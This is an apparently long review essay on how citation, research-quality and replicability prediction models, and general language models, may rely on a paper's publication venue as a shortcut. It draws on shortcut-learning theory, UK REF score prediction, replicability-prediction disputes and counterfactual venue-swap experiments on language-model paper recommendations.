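Both manipulations have counterparts in citation data. Venue is an explicit field, while a network has to infer novelty or clarity from thousands of words. Scale can differ for arbitrary reasons. Lu and colleagues score venue from 1 to 5 and reproducibility as 0 or 1, so venue has the larger range unless the software rescales the scores. Hermann and colleagues found excess reliance in ordinary photographs, though they did not test citation models. When they trained a network to recognise birds, its accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much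 further than an optimal classifier's would have, and making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced the problem.

A model that combines a venue field with text may also learn venue first, even when the text would reduce its error more. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) finds that a network with two kinds of input may first learn the one that reduces the error less, as happened in its toy example.

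### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature first would do no harm if the network then learned the others equally well. Whether it does depends partly on the loss function. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the model is more confident. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss, and each example contributes to it in proportion to

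1 / (1 + e^m)

Suppose a classifier has to identify papers that will be highly cited. At the start, the margin m is 0 and every paper contributes 0.5. Once venue alone has raised a paper's margin to 4, that paper contributes 0.018, about 28 times less. Any useful evidence in its text then has very little influence on the weights.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to another. Their proof covers two classes, two coupled features and very wide networks. They also trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the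 network used only the horizontal position and no longer learned the curve. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this. They note that starvation can also be useful, because it prevents the network from learning weak features that might lead to overfitting. This benefit depends on the dominant feature still working on new data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports the account of the early stages by proving that, in a simplified model and under a stated condition, networks learn the spurious feature faster than the core one.

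Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, strengthened the argument by using data that gave a model no statistical reason to rely on a shortcut. One feature always equals the label, so the best possible classifier would ignore the shortcut, which equals the label 90% of the time. The shortcut is ten times as large as that feature, and the remaining 298 inputs are noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

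When some linear rule can classify all the training examples correctly, cross-entropy training moves towards the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut is ten times as large as the perfect feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut misclassifies about 100 of the 1,000 training examples, but the model can correct these by fitting their noise. New examples that contradict the shortcut have different noise, so the correction fails. Accuracy was about 30% on those examples and about 90% on examples where the shortcut was right.

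Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, agree that maximising margins contributes to reliance on shortcuts, but show that it is not the only cause. When they added a penalty on large margins, a linear model could still depend mainly on the shortcut. The same happened with squared error, which does not keep pushing margins higher.

Lu and colleagues, for example, train on the squared difference of log citations, and starvation is milder with this squared-error loss. If training in the linear example has already given venue its best single weight of 0.667, the covariance between the text and the remaining error has fallen from 1 to 1/3. The gradient for text has therefore fallen to a third of its starting value rather than almost to zero, and with enough further training the model reaches the optimal weights.

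In practice, modellers stop training early or penalise large weights, and both can make the model rely more on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression in which the outcome depends only on a core feature and random noise, while a spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. With enough examples and no penalty, the model on average does not rely on the spurious feature. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error, changes this. In the linear example, suppose the text measured merit perfectly, so T = Q. Without a penalty, text would get a weight of 1 and venue 0. With λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.79 and 0.13, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight.

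Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on similar test data falls in the range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning a model on held-out papers can therefore strengthen a shortcut. Lu and colleagues use the error on papers from 2019, one year after their training data ends, to decide when to stop training, and a venue's standing usually changes little in a year. Large models can behave as if they had a penalty even when the modeller adds none. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and found that fully trained two-layer networks with little or no penalty also relied on spurious features.

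### The long tail and well-represented venues

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group of papers influences the model according to the group's size and how large the model's errors on it are. If the model predicted raw citation counts, the largest errors would come from the few very highly cited papers, many of them in prestigious venues.

Lu and colleagues argue that highly cited papers dominate the average loss, so models predict the rest poorly. The argument is strong for raw counts but weaker for the log scale they use. On that scale, predicting 500 citations for a paper that receives 1,000 gives a squared error of 0.48, and predicting 2 for a paper that receives 4 gives 0.26. Each group's contribution to the loss then depends more on how many papers it contains than on how often they are cited.

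The linear example shows the effect of group size. Suppose venue tracks merit among papers from well-represented venues but is independent of merit among all other papers, and the model must use the same weights for both groups.

| Share of papers for which venue tracks merit | Weight on venue | Weight on text | Error in that group | Error in the other group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
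| 90% | 0.488 | 0.187 | 0.295 | 1.088 | 0.374 |
| 50% | 0.235 | 0.294 | 0.422 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.333 | – | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With a 90% share, the model's average error is 0.374, well below the text-only model's 0.667, but its predictions for the remaining tenth of papers are worse than guessing the average. A model that could tell the groups apart might use different weights for each, although it would have fewer examples for learning the smaller group's weights.

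Lim and colleagues derived a related result for groups that form separate clusters in the data. When a linear model minimises squared error and the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

w = πr / (s + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, r the distance of its centre from zero, and s the average variance within clusters. With r = 1 and s = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the papers gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If papers within each cluster were almost identical, with s = 0.001, the weights would be nearly equal at 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance thus does more damage when papers from the same venue differ widely, as they do in Lu and colleagues' data.

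The long tail also leaves few informative exceptions for a model to learn from. Lu and colleagues train on samples of 10,000 papers. If 2,000 of those came from minor venues and 1% of them became highly cited, the model would have only 20 examples of highly cited papers from minor venues. A flexible network could memorise those 20 papers, just as Puli and colleagues' model fitted the noise of its exceptions, and learn nothing that applies to other papers like them.

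Chance variation in citations may make this worse. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed that ordinary training relies more on spurious correlations when the recorded answers contain errors and data are limited. Citations are a noisy record of merit, so the result could apply to them. But on real benchmark data, methods that resisted such noise did not necessarily outperform ordinary training, and Qiao and Low suspect that the problem is milder in practice.

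### What more data can cure

Training on more papers of the same kind does not remove the statistical reason for relying on venue. The weights of 0.571 and 0.143 follow from the variances, and a larger sample only makes their estimates more precise. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, similarly proved that in linear regression, adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can produce unequal errors between groups, even with infinite data for each group. The inequality does not disappear immediately when a later shift makes the groups alike.

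More data often reduces the excess reliance that comes from the learner. Puli and colleagues' proof applies only when there are many inputs relative to the number of training examples that contradict the shortcut. If a model with 300 inputs had 100,000 training examples instead of 1,000, about 10,000 of them would contradict the shortcut, far too many for the model to correct by fitting noise. In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, the hidden penalty in large models is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves the penalty.

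Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. In an invented example, a venue rule needs 50 bits plus 0.20 extra bits per paper, while a text rule needs 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per paper. The venue rule needs fewer bits in total up to about 6,300 papers, and the text rule needs fewer beyond that. A third rule, which also encodes the habits of individual journals, needs 2,000 bits but no extra bits per paper. Beyond 20,000 papers it has the smallest total, so the model relies on journals again.

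Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with added colours and watermarks. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In a second experiment, they switched from shape to watermarks, which predicted the answer better but were harder to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, but the networks changed gradually and mixed features near the switching points.

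In the linear example, the text-only rule is never the best, however much data there is, because it is harder to learn than the venue-only rule and less accurate, with an error of 0.667 against 0.333. As the data grow, a model moves from using venue alone to using venue and text with the optimal weights, and it stays there. To reduce the weight on venue further, a modeller has to measure the text more accurately or change the mix of training papers, either by collecting papers for which venue is a poor guide or by giving more weight to such papers already in the data.

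## How much accuracy is lost when venue stops tracking the outcome?

In the linear example, the model's error rose from 0.286 to 1.265 when venue no longer tracked merit. Those figures depend on invented noise levels, so they don't show how much accuracy a real citation model would lose. There is little direct evidence on real models. Apart from a robustness test that Lu and colleagues ran on BA-Cite, it comes mostly from models tested on new papers, later years or other fields. These tests don't isolate the effect of venue, because new papers from the same journals preserve the link between venue and outcome, and a change of year or field alters much more than venue.

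### Test designs

A researcher could train a model on papers from some venues and test it on papers from others, but the meaning of the result depends on how the model represents venue. If the input is the journal's name, the model has learned nothing about the names in the test set, so its score measures how well it predicts from other evidence. If the input is a prestige score, the model can still do well by relying on prestige. For example, it may have learned that papers in journals averaging 20 citations usually receive about 20, which will be roughly true of journals outside the training data too. A bad result is also ambiguous, because journals differ in topic, article length and style, and any of these differences could cause errors. A stricter test would use venues whose standing has changed, training the model on papers from before the change and testing it on papers from after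 it.

Ranking papers within a single venue removes venue as a cue, so a model that relied only on venue would rank them at random. But accuracy also falls for a model that has never used venue, because papers in one journal have passed the same selection and differ less in merit. In the linear example, the variance of merit is 1 across all papers but only 1/3 among papers with the same venue score, while the variance of the noise in the text measure stays at 2.

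| Predictor | Correlation with merit, all papers | Correlation with merit, papers with the same venue score |
|---|---|---|
| Venue only | 0.82 | none |
| Text only | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Venue and text | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The text-only model loses about a third of its correlation even though it has no venue input. The drop from 0.85 to 0.38 in the last row therefore overstates the harm from relying on venue. Comparing the two models on the same papers measures that harm better. They tie here because the combined model still uses the text correctly. A network that had failed to learn from the text, as in gradient starvation, would score below 0.38.

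Preprints offer a test without any venue field. Li and Jacobson's results show how well a model can do on preprints using text and date. Their model never used venue, so the results don't show how much accuracy a venue-based model would lose. The outcome also includes any citations the eventual journal adds, and a model may be able to predict that journal from the text.

The most controlled design uses pairs of papers from the same field, year and venue, and asks the model which one received more citations. Guessing gives 50%, and none of the three matched properties can explain a higher score. Keeping only pairs with a large citation gap raises the accuracy, because a paper with 200 citations is easier to tell from one with 2 than a paper with 12 is from one with 10. A good score on matched pairs doesn't show whether the same model would rely on venue when the venues differ. To test that,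 researchers could add pairs in which the less prestigious venue published the more cited paper. Even a model that weighed venue correctly would get many of those wrong, so researchers would need to compare its score with that of a text-only model.

Researchers have used counterfactual swap tests on language models, changing only a paper's stated venue and measuring how far the prediction moves. These tests show how much a model relies on the venue field, but they cannot measure its accuracy after a shift, because nobody knows how many citations the paper would have received in the other venue.

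### Quality scores in the UK Research Excellence Framework

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national assessment that the United Kingdom uses to allocate research funding to universities. Expert panels score articles for originality, significance and rigour. In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could supply some of those scores. They obtained the panels' provisional scores for 84,966 articles published from 2014 to 2018 and merged them into three levels, the lowest of which earns no funding. They trained separate models for each REF subject area except classics, which had only 56 articles.

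Thelwall and colleagues compared three sets of inputs. The smallest had nine, including the article's citations adjusted for field and year, the number of authors and countries, the authors' citation records, and the readability of the abstract. The second added the journal's average citation rate. The largest, with 1,000 inputs, also included journal names and words and phrases from titles and abstracts. They trained models with 32 learning methods on random samples of 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles, tested each model on the remaining articles, and repeated this ten times.

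With half of the articles for training, the best models were right 72% of the time, in chemistry and in economics. Some subjects have a very common score that a model could always guess, so Thelwall and colleagues also report accuracy above this baseline:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The largest improvement was a model that removed 42% of the error left by always guessing the same outcome. Its accuracy was 72%, which implies a baseline of about 52%, so it removed 20 of the 48 percentage points of error. The reduction was at least 30% in seven subject areas, which were economics and areas in the health and physical sciences. In the arts and humanities and most social sciences, the models were little better than constant guessing.

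The correlations between predicted and actual scores for individual articles follow a similar pattern:

| Subject area | Articles | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 |
| Economics | 1,083 | 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.51 |
| Computer science | 3,292 | 0.38 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 |
| Art and design | 665 | 0.03 |

Engineering had the most articles but only a modest correlation, so a shortage of data does not explain all of these differences. The figures may be slightly too high, because Thelwall and colleagues report the best result from many methods for each subject.

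In the study, adding journal names tended to improve accuracy slightly. A model might therefore lose little without them, but its inputs still included the journal's citation rate, so this doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing all information about venue. On the other hand, if seeing the journal's name influenced the panels' scores, a model gained accuracy by reproducing that influence.

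None of these figures measures how accurate a model would be on new venues. Thelwall and colleagues split the data by article, so papers from the same journal could be in both the training and test sets, and a model could apply what it had learned about a journal to other articles in it. They also warn that they can't guarantee accuracy in a future assessment, because the words in the model would not cover new topics and average citation counts may keep rising.

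Regrouping the articles gives indirect evidence that the useful signals differ by subject. When Thelwall and colleagues sorted the articles by the Scopus database's broad fields, accuracy was more than 30% above the baseline only in the multidisciplinary field. Merging the REF's own subject areas also reduced accuracy. Scopus assigns fields to whole journals, often several at once, so each broad field mixes many kinds of research, which a single model fits less well. But Thelwall and colleagues trained new models for each grouping, so the drop doesn't measure the loss from applying, say, a chemistry model to economics.

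For funding, the totals for each university matter more than individual articles. In clinical medicine, the correlation between actual and predicted scores was 0.56 for articles, 0.90 for universities' average scores and 0.998 for their total scores. The last figure is so high largely because a university that submits more articles has a higher total, whether the scores are actual or predicted.

Even with such correlations, a university's score can shift enough to matter financially. In one procedure, experts scored the articles the model was least certain about until its predictions for the rest were 85% accurate. In clinical medicine, they had to score 80% of the articles. For the remaining articles, the average shift for the most affected university was 12% of its funding-weighted score, or 1.5% when all its journal articles were included. In biological sciences, the corresponding figures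 were 63% and 3.9%. Universities with high average scores tended to lose, because an error on a top-rated article can only lower its score. Any imperfect model would have this effect, so it is not evidence of a venue shortcut.

### Later years and other fields

When a model is tested on papers published after its training years, the standing of venues may have changed. Cao and colleagues' model, which uses venue, had about a tenth more error on such papers. Recent models based on text alone have lost less accuracy. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose the more cited of two papers from their titles, abstracts and dates. They used 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024 to make 720,341 training pairs, each with two papers from the same field and period.

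Each model judged every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 82.7% on pairs like those in its training data and 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025. This shows no sign of a loss, although the 2025 pairs may have been slightly easier, since the same model before training scored 69.7% on the first set and 71.7% on the second. *SciImpact* (2026) also found that citation predictions from titles and abstracts were about equally accurate for papers from each five-year period between 2001 and 2020.

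Li and Jacobson's text model lost accuracy on recent preprints, probably because the mix of fields had changed. Tong and colleagues compared papers only within a field, so such a change would affect their results less. A text model's stability does not show how the accuracy of a model that uses venue would change over time.

The loss from changing fields varied greatly between models. Tong and colleagues trained one version of each model on computer science alone and tested it on other fields. The results for physics, in percent, were:

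| Base model | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.8 | 60.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

The two Qwen3 models were 10 to 14 points worse in physics when trained only on computer science. The two Qwen2.5 models lost less than one point. A single figure for the accuracy lost by changing fields would therefore be misleading, even for models that learn the same task from the same kind of data.

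Tong and colleagues also ran something close to a within-venue test. They took 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and asked the models which paper in each pair had the higher review scores. All the papers were submitted to the same conference, so venue could not help the models choose. The best citation-trained model scored 88.5%, up from 76.8% before training. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about papers' reception beyond what venue could supply. This result is not directly comparable with a ranking of one journal's articles by citations, because the outcome was reviewers' opinions and the submissions include rejected papers, so they probably vary more in quality than one journal's published articles do.

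Another test paired papers linked to the same computer-science professor and from the same quarter and subfield. Training still improved accuracy by at least 8 points, so the models had learned more than how to recognise famous researchers' work. But one professor's papers can appear in very different venues, so a model could still have improved its accuracy by inferring the likely venue from the abstract.

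### The dispute over predicting replicability

Replications are expensive, so a model of replicability has to learn from a few hundred papers before its developers use it on thousands of others. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model on the text of 388 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. They then applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six top psychology journals had published in two decades. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), Uzzi put the model's accuracy at about 75%, level with prediction markets in which experts bet on the results of replications. The model gave the papers an average replication chance of about 42%, and its scores were unrelated to the prestige of the authors' universities.

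Molly Crockett and colleagues objected in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), and some of them explain the argument in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388 training papers, and even a small difference between the two sets can greatly change a model's accuracy. Researchers could also learn to write in whatever style the model scores highly.

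Wu and colleagues checked for transfer by training a model on one subfield of psychology and testing it on another, as AI Snake Oil acknowledges. This comes close to testing on new venues, because journals largely determine the subfields. The critics reply that all the training papers had been thought important enough to replicate and came from journals usually considered prestigious, so a test within this set cannot represent the whole literature. The 14,126 papers also came from top journals, so the results don't show how the model would perform on papers from minor ones. The finding about university prestige also doesn't settle whether journal prestige correlates with replicability.

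Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt the model in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen study that replicated scores higher than one that did not, where chance is 0.5. The original model had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 68%, and the rebuilt one had 0.68 and 63%. They also found 37 duplicate entries and three papers with conflicting outcomes among the 388 training papers. After they removed these and adjusted the method, the AUC was 0.76, so duplicates did not explain the model's apparent success.

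They were more concerned about what the model had learned. Its scores rose with the number of nouns in a paper (correlation 0.29) and fell with the number of named entities (−0.45). Of 220 measures of language, 75 correlated significantly with the scores, though only five did after correcting for the number of tests. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos argue that journals' writing conventions may therefore affect the estimated replicability of whole subfields. If a journal's style resembles that of the training papers that failed to replicate, the model may give lower scores to everything the journal publishes.

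A correlation between writing style and replication does not prove that a model is using style to infer the venue, because careful researchers may also write differently. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues studied 299 papers whose findings had been tested by replication. The papers that replicated used more detailed and confident language, and those that failed used vaguer, more positive language. Adding the text to a long list of other information raised the AUC from 0.696 to 0.725, but the improvement was not reliable in so small a data set, since the model with text did better in only 70% of 10,000 random splits. The gain was larger, from 0.673 to 0.820, when they trained on papers from before 2012 and tested on newer ones, but the newer papers were only about a fifth of the data, or some 60 studies. The controls they list include discipline,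 keywords, sample size and effect size, but not the journal, so house style could account for part of the gain.

Public competitions have since provided a harder test. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) asked teams to give the probability that each of 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The organisers graded the predictions with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The test claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, a large US research programme on the credibility of findings, and those in the third came from a separate project on health behaviour.

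| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, teams had training data from earlier replication projects, and none of them did better than a constant guess on the new claims. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* explains that before the second round, teams also received the first round's outcomes, which came from the same programme as the claims they now had to predict. Every team then beat the constant guess. The organisers' preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. When the source changed again in the third round, nearly half the teams did worse than the constant guess.

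One would expect this pattern if the models relied on signals specific to a set of studies. But new teams joined in each round, returning teams could improve their methods, and 41 claims is a small sample. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams also expected too many successes because the replication rate had fallen from 55% to 46%. This can explain only a little, since adding 9 percentage points to every prediction of an otherwise well-calibrated model raises its Brier score by 0.09², or about 0.008. In the third round, the models still separated stronger from weaker claims fairly well, but their probabilities became less reliable, especially for their most confident predictions.

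*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI systems tested in the SCORE programme failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. Two methods of collecting human predictions had success rates of 76% and 78%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

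Even this programme would be too small to test venue well. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) covers 164 papers from 54 journals, or about three per journal. A researcher could hold out whole journals but, with so few papers from each, could not tell whether an error came from the journal or from the particular papers.

### A measured case from medicine

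The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of a shortcut comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test how well models transfer to hospitals that supplied no training data. The detector did worse on scans from those hospitals.

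An invented example shows how large such a drop can be. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 scans from hospital A, where 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. It learns only to tell the hospitals apart, so it scores every scan from A higher than every scan from B. On new scans from the same two hospitals, its AUC is 0.78, because 97% of the pneumonia cases come from A and 59% of the other scans come from B. At a third hospital, all scans receive the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

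The same calculation applies to a citation model that has learned only to recognise journals. Recognising the two hospitals would have been useless from the start if their pneumonia rates had been equal. The comparison is limited, though, because a famous journal brings a paper some of its citations, while a hospital's scanner does not cause pneumonia. A citation model that ignored the journal would therefore lose accuracy even in a new set of journals, if prestige had the same effect there.

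### When removing a spurious feature does harm

Removing a feature that has no effect of its own on the outcome can also make a model less accurate, and some groups can suffer more than others, as Khani and Liang (2021) showed in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a paper's citation score and venue score both equal its clarity plus its novelty. Every paper in the training data has a novelty of 0, so the papers differ only in clarity. Without venue, the model gives clarity a weight of 1, and the weight on novelty stays at 0 because novelty never varies. With venue, the model can fit the same papers perfectly by giving clarity and venue a weight of 0.5 each. Training that favours small weights will produce this solution, since its squared weights sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for clarity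 alone.

Two new papers then arrive, each with a clarity of 0, a novelty of 1 and a true score of 1. One is from a field whose journals still value novelty, and the other is from a field whose journals avoid it.

| | Venue score | Prediction with venue | Error with venue | Prediction without venue | Error without venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals value novelty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
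| Journals avoid novelty | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting venue doubles the error for the first paper and reduces it by a third for the second. Venue was useful in the first field because it carried information about novelty that the training papers could not provide. The average error for the two papers is 1 with or without venue, so a developer who looked only at the average would see no difference. Developers have to report errors separately for each group, and the groups must include fields in which venue selects for different things.

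Citation modellers cannot simply adopt the remedy that has done best elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell et al., 2024) compared the standard tests for methods that reduce reliance on spurious features and found that a method that does very well on one test can do poorly on another. A method's success at recognising birds against unusual backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that it will help with venue. Venue also influences the citations a paper receives, whereas the background of a photograph has no influence on the bird's species, and the correct label is in doubt more often for citations than for birds.

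## Do language models judge papers by their venue?

The models in the previous sections mostly learned from papers with known citations or scores. People now also ask general-purpose language models to recommend and review papers. These models learned from text that includes the reputations of journals and universities, so they too could rely on venue. Most experiments find that they rely on prestige to some extent, changing their answers when a paper's stated venue, author or affiliation changes but its content does not. The size of the effect varies greatly, and few experiments separate venue from other signs of prestige.

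### The counterfactual swap test

A counterfactual swap test can change any of a paper's metadata, not just its venue. Since the content stays the same, any systematic difference between the model's answers before and after the swap is an effect of the metadata. If f(x, v) is the model's score for a paper with content x and stated venue v, the effect of venue is the average over many papers of

f(x, top venue) − f(x, minor venue)

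When the model chooses one paper from a list, experimenters instead count how often its choice changes, which they call the flip rate.

A flip rate can overstate the effect, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model, given one fixed prompt, picks paper A 85% of the time and paper B 15%. Two runs of that prompt will disagree 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time. Experimenters can measure this variation by repeating the unchanged prompt.

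The test also measures reliance on venue, which is not always an error. Even the best possible predictor in the linear example would change its prediction when the venue is swapped. Reliance is harder to defend when a user asks which paper best answers a question, because a journal's prestige is weak evidence of a paper's relevance.

### Recommending papers with altered metadata

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight language models to recommend one of 10 candidate papers for each of 250 research questions and briefly justify the choice. The researchers wrote the questions on 25 computer-science topics and matched each with papers of varying prestige. The prompt listed each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indices.

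Each question came in three versions. The original version had the true metadata. The flipped version swapped the metadata of high- and low-prestige papers. For example, it swapped the details of a 767-citation paper from NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, with those of a 60-citation paper from a little-known venue. The boosted version gave papers of middling prestige elite venues and affiliations, higher h-indices and three to five times as many citations. Titles, abstracts and the order of the papers stayed the same.

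Flipping changed 39.2% of the recommendations and boosting changed 21.7%. The rates for each model, averaged over three versions of the instructions, were:

| Model | Changed by flipping | Changed by boosting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
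| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The three commercial models at the top are the newest, and the other five are small open models from earlier generations. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, had a flip rate of 37.6%, within the range of the open models, so being commercial does not by itself explain the lower rates at the top. The rates also varied by topic, from 15.7% for papers on attention mechanisms to 57.8% for those on text summarisation.

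Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because Jinadu and colleagues used the models' default settings, which allow random variation. They did not repeat the unchanged prompts, so they could not measure how many. Boosting changed more than a fifth of the recommendations but raised the share going to middle-tier papers only from 20.8% to 22.8%, so many of those changes may have been random. Even if all of them were, flipping changed the commercial models' recommendations more often than boosting did, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

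The shift between tiers is better evidence of an effect, because random variation would not consistently favour one tier. With the true metadata, the models chose top-tier papers 52.1% of the time, although these made up only 30% of the candidates. After flipping, their share fell to 32.5%, while the share of low-tier papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. But the models did not simply pick the most prestigious entry. When they changed their choice after flipping, they moved to a paper with a higher overall prestige score only 40.9% of the time, compared with 68.2% after boosting.

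Flipping changed all the prestige details together, so these results do not isolate the effect of venue. In a pilot with three of the small models, Jinadu and colleagues attached different metadata to the same title and abstract and estimated each detail's effect. Venue had the largest effect. A rise of one standard deviation in venue prestige multiplied the odds of a recommendation by about 1.24, compared with 1.18 for the authors' median h-index and 0.97 for affiliation. But the five details together explained little of the variation in the models' choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.033), and the pilot did not include the commercial models.

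The models also had only abstracts to read, and the commercial ones answered without extended reasoning. More text or more reasoning might reduce the effect.

### Tests that vary the venue or website

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of venue alone by giving twelve small and medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of papers with equivalent content but different venue labels. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They also favoured the ACL conference for computational linguistics and CVPR for computer vision.

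The models therefore used the venue's name partly as evidence of expertise in the topic, which a single prestige score cannot represent. But general prestige also seemed to matter, since *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked highly across fields. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names with each venue's h5-index, a measure of its recent citations, the models consistently preferred higher values.

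The largest reported effect of a journal's name comes from a test in which models rated people. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to give scores from 0 to 10 to invented applicants for scholarships, research jobs, loans, health research grants and development funding. In Study 3, which used 1,440 requests, the applicants differed only in their university and the journal they had published in. The university was either MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, and the journal was either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (NCML), a little-known open-access journal.

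| Institution | Average score with *Nature* | Average score with NCML |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

On average, *Nature* added 1.94 points and MIT added 0.34. The journal's effect ranged from 0.88 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures are weak evidence about how models rate papers. The prompts contained no paper, and a publication in *Nature* is real evidence about a candidate because editors and reviewers selected the work. The two journals are also extreme opposites, so a more ordinary pair would probably produce a smaller difference. NCML's name also ties the candidate to a niche subject, which may have lowered the scores regardless of prestige. Leyva-Vázquez is NCML's editor-in-chief.

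*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, all from 2026. Song and colleagues compared results that met the same requirements and rotated their order so that position could not explain the choice. These four models selected papers from ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's website, 13 to 18 percentage points more often than papers from an average website. The difference was 3 points for the older Llama 3.1 8B.

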